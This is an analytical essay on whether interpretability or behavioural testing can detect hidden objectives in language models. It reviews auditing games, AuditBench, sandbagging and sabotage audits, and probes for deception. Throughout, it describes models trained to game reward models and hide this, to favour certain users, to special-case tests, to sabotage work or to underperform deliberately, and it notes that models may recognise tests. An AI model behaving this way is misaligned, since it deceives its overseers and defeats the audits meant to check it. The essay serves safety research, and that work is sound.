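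No evidence from the three main models passed these controls. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and scrambled changes to its activations differed in size. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that access to the cause is "not established", which seems right. The addition study looks fairly good by the same standard, because suppressing a particular digit gave a particular wrong answer and not just a worse one. The unexpected 91 is a reason for some caution.

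In related work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, their texts suggested this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed it. The signs tended to become less common when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic, as one would expect if the signs reflected a real suspicion. But the researchers don't think the percentages measure how strongly the model suspected it was being tested.

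### Is it enough to explain the content?

A defender of the model could say that we are asking too much of it. People who explain how they got 95 talk about tens and ones, not about what happened in their brains, and nobody calls their explanation false. They explain the content of the problem, which is usually what the other person wants to know.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) provides some support for this view. Choi counts a brain or a machine as knowing addition if one fixed procedure gives it correct answers for numbers of any length. Choi also thinks that people and language models answer most familiar questions by taking a few steps from stored results. If so, an explanation can stop when it reaches background knowledge that people share. Someone who hears "carry the 1" doesn't need to know how memory stores the fact that 6 + 9 is 15.

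This defence works for several questions. The model's reply shows why 36 + 59 must be 95, a user can check the answer against it, and a child could learn to add from it. It correctly explains the sum, much as the pharmacist's account of growing teeth correctly explained MYCIN's tetracycline rule. Both explanations are correct because of facts outside the program.

But the researchers asked the model how *it* had got the answer. The defence overlooks a level of description between numbers and neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Explanatory faithfulness is about the algorithm. "I carried the 1" is a claim about the algorithm, and it can be false at that level. A person who estimated the sum, noticed that it had to end in 5 and then claimed to have carried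 the 1 would be wrong too.

The difference matters for predicting what the model will do next. Anyone who can carry can add six-digit numbers by repeating the same step. The method of estimating and matching the last digit doesn't extend so easily. For 36 + 59, the estimate has to be within about 5 of the true sum, or roughly 5 per cent. For a sum of about a million, it would still have to be within about 5, or five parts in a million, unless the model had further paths for the other digits. A user who believed the explanation would expect the model to handle long sums more reliably than its method warrants. By Choi's definition, a circuit that needs more parts for longer numbers computes sums but doesn't *know* addition. Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku knows addition in this sense depends on its procedure, which its reply describes incorrectly.

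The model also couldn't show any working in a one-word answer. A model that writes out each column before answering may use those steps to reach its answer, and the user can check them line by line. But Lindsey and colleagues found other cases in which a model's written reasoning didn't match its internal steps.

Sometimes an explanation in terms of content does describe what happened inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The natural explanation is that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. So it had used the state to reach its answer, although it also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. This explanation sounds no more convincing than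 the one about carrying, and a user who had only the two explanations couldn't have told which was faithful.

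## Searching a model for a hidden objective

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it did addition, but nothing suggests that it was hiding anything. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that did hide an objective, and asked four teams of researchers to identify it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the exercise and quotes two of the people who ran it.

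The hidden objective was to get high scores from *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers taught a version of Claude about 52 invented biases of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs in the dish. They trained the model to aim for high scores instead of what users wanted, and then not to admit this when questioned.

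None of the teams knew the model's hidden objective at the start. Three could examine the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it, as an outside developer would. The first three teams found the objective, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

Several kinds of evidence pointed to the hidden aim. Researchers found features inside the model that became active when the aim was influencing it, even if the user's question was innocuous. They also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and Marks says this simulated user would sometimes reveal everything. The second method is behavioural, but it is very different from asking the model to explain itself.

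### Internals or training data?

The three teams that succeeded had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth team had neither. No team had only one of the two, so the comparison doesn't show whether the three teams succeeded because they had access to the internals.

| | Without training data | With training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Without internals** | One team, which failed | Not tried |
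| **With internals** | Not tried | Three teams, which all succeeded |

Training data is a separate kind of evidence from a model's behaviour or its internals. Like a car's service history, it records what was done, so an investigator may not need to look inside. For example, anyone who found the documents about reward models and chocolate in the training data would have had a strong hint about the hidden objective.

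Four teams is also a very small sample. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

Seth and Sankarapu cite the exercise as a success for looking inside the model. They correctly say that teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed the team "denied data access", but those teams differed in both tools and data access.

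AI agents later repeated the exercise many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. According to Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42 per cent of the time. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both important to success. In one run, an agent suspected from the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to it. The researchers had developed the agents on the same exercise, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

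*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model built from Meta's Llama 3.3. Simple behavioural methods failed to uncover its aim. One of the model's internal features was active when the model catered to the invented biases, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers didn't test whether finding this feature would help auditors, and are unsure whether it would have. The feature was also active on the training documents that described the biases, so an auditor who had those documents too could have linked the feature to the biases. Access to both a model's internals and its training data may therefore be more useful than access to either alone.

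### Fifty-six models that don't confess

In a larger study, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The agent never had the training data, so the study can show what access to a model's internals adds to conversation with it.

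Access to the models' internals added surprisingly little. With ordinary chat alone, the agent won 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools were all behavioural. The best raised the win rate to 58.0 per cent by having a second AI model write the openings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read or altered internals raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent with one group of models, made little difference with another, and did slightly worse than chat alone with models that had stronger training against confessing.

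One model was biased against laws that regulate AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 of 16 when it could also see the model's features, and 15 of 16 with the best behavioural tool. No internal tool helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had the model write user messages, the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the favouritism.

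These results support the substitution claim better than most of the evidence so far, but with qualifications. The best behavioural tool succeeded mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, where it worked in more than 80 per cent of attempts. A model trained this way seems to reproduce something like those documents when it continues a text, so the tool may succeed partly by recovering the training data. That would fit the suspicion that the data mattered a good deal in the first exercise.

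The other qualification is that many of these models displayed their behaviour in ordinary answers, even though they rarely admitted to it. Someone could notice that a model flatters every user, for example, without the model admitting it. An aim that never showed during testing would be much harder to find from outside.

The agent was also poor at using what it saw inside the models. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. Its features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might use the same tools better.

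One internal tool, which altered the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Researchers who question a model while altering its internals therefore need to check its confessions as carefully as its denials. This weakens the case for that method, whose proponents already concede that conversation may be the wrong tool for a model that successfully deceives people.

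### What a clean record is worth

Behavioural tests can reveal a problem. In January 2026 Anthropic described an audit of three models it had trained to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data. A human auditor working with an AI agent examined these and two harmless models without knowing which were which, and identified all three sabotaging models and neither of the harmless ones. Anthropic had not trained the sabotaging models to be hard to detect.

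Seth and Sankarapu accept evidence of this kind, but they object to using it to conclude that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it gives the same answers as a model without one, so no number of tests of this kind can distinguish the two.

The argument can be put in probabilities. Let p be the probability, before a test, that a model has a hidden objective. Let c be the test's *catch rate*, the share of such models that fail it, and f its *false-alarm rate*, the share of other models that fail it. Then

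P(hidden objective, given a pass) = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 500 of 10,000 models, or 5 per cent, have a hidden objective. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real share.

| Test | Models with a hidden objective that pass | Other models that pass | Chance that a model that passes has a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model passes | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
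| Catches half, with 1% false alarms | 250 | 9,405 | 2.6% |
| Catches 95%, with 1% false alarms | 25 | 9,405 | 0.3% |

In the first row, passing the test changes nothing. The same would be true if some models failed, as long as both kinds failed equally often. An internal test with a high catch rate, as in the last row, would be far more informative, but because of its catch rate rather than because it looks inside the model. An internal test that catches only half the models with a hidden objective leaves more than half of the original worry.

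The better models hide their objectives, the more behavioural tests resemble the first row. In AuditBench, the agent with the best behavioural tool identified hidden behaviours more than half the time, which is closer to the second row. That study included no harmless models, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The argument applies fully only to a model that shows nothing under test. Seth and Sankarapu worry about such models partly because researchers have reported that models can distinguish tests from real use. They say they would revise their view if behavioural tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely.

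This possibility also limits the comparison with medicine. A trial can show that a drug works even when nobody knows its mechanism, but the drug can't behave differently because it is in a trial. Seth and Sankarapu give a related reply to people who cite the testing of aircraft and medical devices. They point out that engineers know the main ways these fail, and that physics limits the conditions they will meet.

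Their claim about the law is less well supported than their logical argument. They say governments increasingly want evidence that models have no hidden objectives, based on 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents. They checked only four of these against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

The pilot scheme they propose also doesn't quite address their own problem. A company would state that its model reliably does something, such as refusing to help make biological weapons. Independent experts would then check whether the model's activations show that it recognises such requests, whether disabling certain parts stops the refusals, and whether the relevant pattern arose during safety training. These checks could help show why the model refuses. But the scheme requires a claim that someone can check on a set of examples, and "it has no hidden objective" can't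 be checked that way.

### Where a catch rate would come from

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses with 1 per cent false alarms.

Those figures are for individual responses, however, and the table is about models. If an honest model gives 100 answers and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The catch rate and false-alarm rate for whole models would depend on how many alarms an auditor required before flagging a model.

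Another limitation, as *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out, is that a probe can show whether a model has a misaligned objective but not what the objective is. With the best test in the table, 475 of the 570 models that fail would have a hidden objective, so a failure would be well worth investigating, but it wouldn't show what the model was trying to do. An auditor would have to find that out by other means, such as talking to the model.

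The larger difficulty is that researchers can measure a catch rate only on models whose objectives they already know, usually because they trained those objectives in. In AuditBench, average success across all tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and started from the same Llama model, differing only in their training, so the rate on the easiest group would have been a very poor estimate of the rate on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues add that an objective instilled by short, narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that develops by itself.

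Exercises with human auditors are more realistic but can't supply detection rates. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team of auditors search ten models for those that deliberately did badly on tests. They explain that they couldn't estimate a detection rate because the team couldn't repeat the search once it knew the answers. The three successes in Marks's exercise don't establish a rate either. If each team had only an even chance of finding the aim, all three would still have succeeded one time in eight. They also searched the same model, so their success is weak evidence of how well auditors would do on another.

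Marks hopes that companies will one day give a new model to auditors who are very good at finding hidden objectives, and take some assurance if they find none. How much assurance depends on how often the auditors find a hidden objective when there is one. If they raise false alarms on 1 per cent of models without hidden objectives, they would need to catch about 98 per cent of models with them for a clean result to lower the estimated probability of a hidden objective from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of having that catch rate, they would have to examine roughly 160 models with hidden objectives and miss none. Even then, the rate would apply only to models similar to those 160.

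### Is mechanistic interpretability reliable enough?

Some researchers doubt that mechanistic interpretability will ever be reliable enough for this work. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. Shortening the explanation also means leaving out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

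They also think the field has a poor record. Researchers used one method to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to a model, until others randomized some of the model's layers and found that the highlights barely changed. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds in a different set of texts. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a large model that performed one task, but those parts performed it less well when the task's format changed slightly.

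The argument from size is weaker than it seems, because an auditor wants to answer one question about a model, not summarize everything it does. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 fits in a paragraph, and nobody expects to rebuild the model from it. The point about rare cases is more serious, because a hidden objective might affect only a few of a model's answers.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusts them. This still means reading and altering a model's internals rather than relying on its behaviour, so their disagreement with mechanistic researchers is about the level at which to look. Their approach has problems too, since the honesty adjustment that produced false confessions in AuditBench was a method of this kind.

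Nanda used to think mechanistic interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for very capable AI. He now thinks neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to provide them without a breakthrough. In his view, people who point out the flaws of behavioural tests often overlook similar flaws in interpretability. Its tools miss things, researchers have no known correct answers to measure their progress against, and it isn't clear how much of a model someone would have to understand before ruling out deception. He is less sure what would happen if many capable AI systems took over the research.

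Nanda still wants to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence. A weak test is useful if it catches models that the other tests miss. Suppose two tests each catch half of the models with hidden objectives and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden objective, passing one test reduces that to about 2.6 per cent. Passing the second reduces it to about 1.3 per cent if the tests' errors are independent, but barely changes it if both tests miss the same models. An internal test and a behavioural test probably overlap less in what they miss than two tests of the same kind. Seth and Sankarapu hope for a similar benefit from their three internal signs, but all three come from the same activations and could mislead in the same way.

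### Judging methods by results

Under the "pragmatic" approach that Nanda's team has adopted, researchers judge a method by whether it improves results on tasks that matter for safety. The blogger Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers then both take on the extra work of using a model's internals and have to compete with simpler methods that don't need them. In this view, research survives if it raises scores on the tasks, whether or not anyone learns how the model works.

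Yogesh's example is the method that turns activations into text. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the text, and the text may describe thoughts the model never had. These are fair objections to treating the text as an explanation, but they matter less if an auditor only uses it to get ideas to check. Researchers used it this way to find the faulty training data that made Claude use Russian unexpectedly.

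A better reason to worry about judging methods only by their scores is that a probe can detect deception very well on test cases without anyone understanding why. Such a probe is in the same position as the pneumonia model, which also did well on held-out records. The probe may be detecting something that merely accompanied deception in the test cases. Someone who knew what it was responding to would have a better chance of predicting when it would fail.

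### A survey of the field

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) surveys the field and finds that many researchers assume that understanding how models work makes them safer, but hardly anyone has tested this.

They agree with Seth and Sankarapu that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and they list proving its absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. But they warn against saying that a model contains no circuit for deception just because nobody has found one. If researchers examined 30 per cent of the computation, the circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. They want reports to state which parts of a model researchers searched. Together, their remarks imply that proving a capability absent requires internal evidence that current methods can't supply.

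Internal methods have detected some problems that a model's behaviour didn't reveal. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code only under certain conditions, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Probes on the model's activations predicted almost perfectly when it was about to write insecure code. But the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for.

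Even careful work on small networks can need revision. In 2023 researchers published an account of how such networks learn a type of algebra. In 2024 a second team argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete. Barez and colleagues conclude that mechanistic findings are the best explanations so far and that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. This is close to Nanda's position.

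Failing to find something is even weaker evidence of its absence when researchers search a substitute model built from features, like the one they used to trace 36 + 59. According to the survey, a substitute can give the same outputs as the original through a different computation. Finding no circuit for deception in the substitute therefore wouldn't show that the original has none.

A complete list of the original model's parts wouldn't show whether it has a hidden objective either, because the list would describe what each part does but not what the parts do together. One model might add chocolate to a recipe to raise its score, and another might add it because the user asked for a cake. Both models could contain parts that represent scores, recipes and chocolate, each with a single, clear job.
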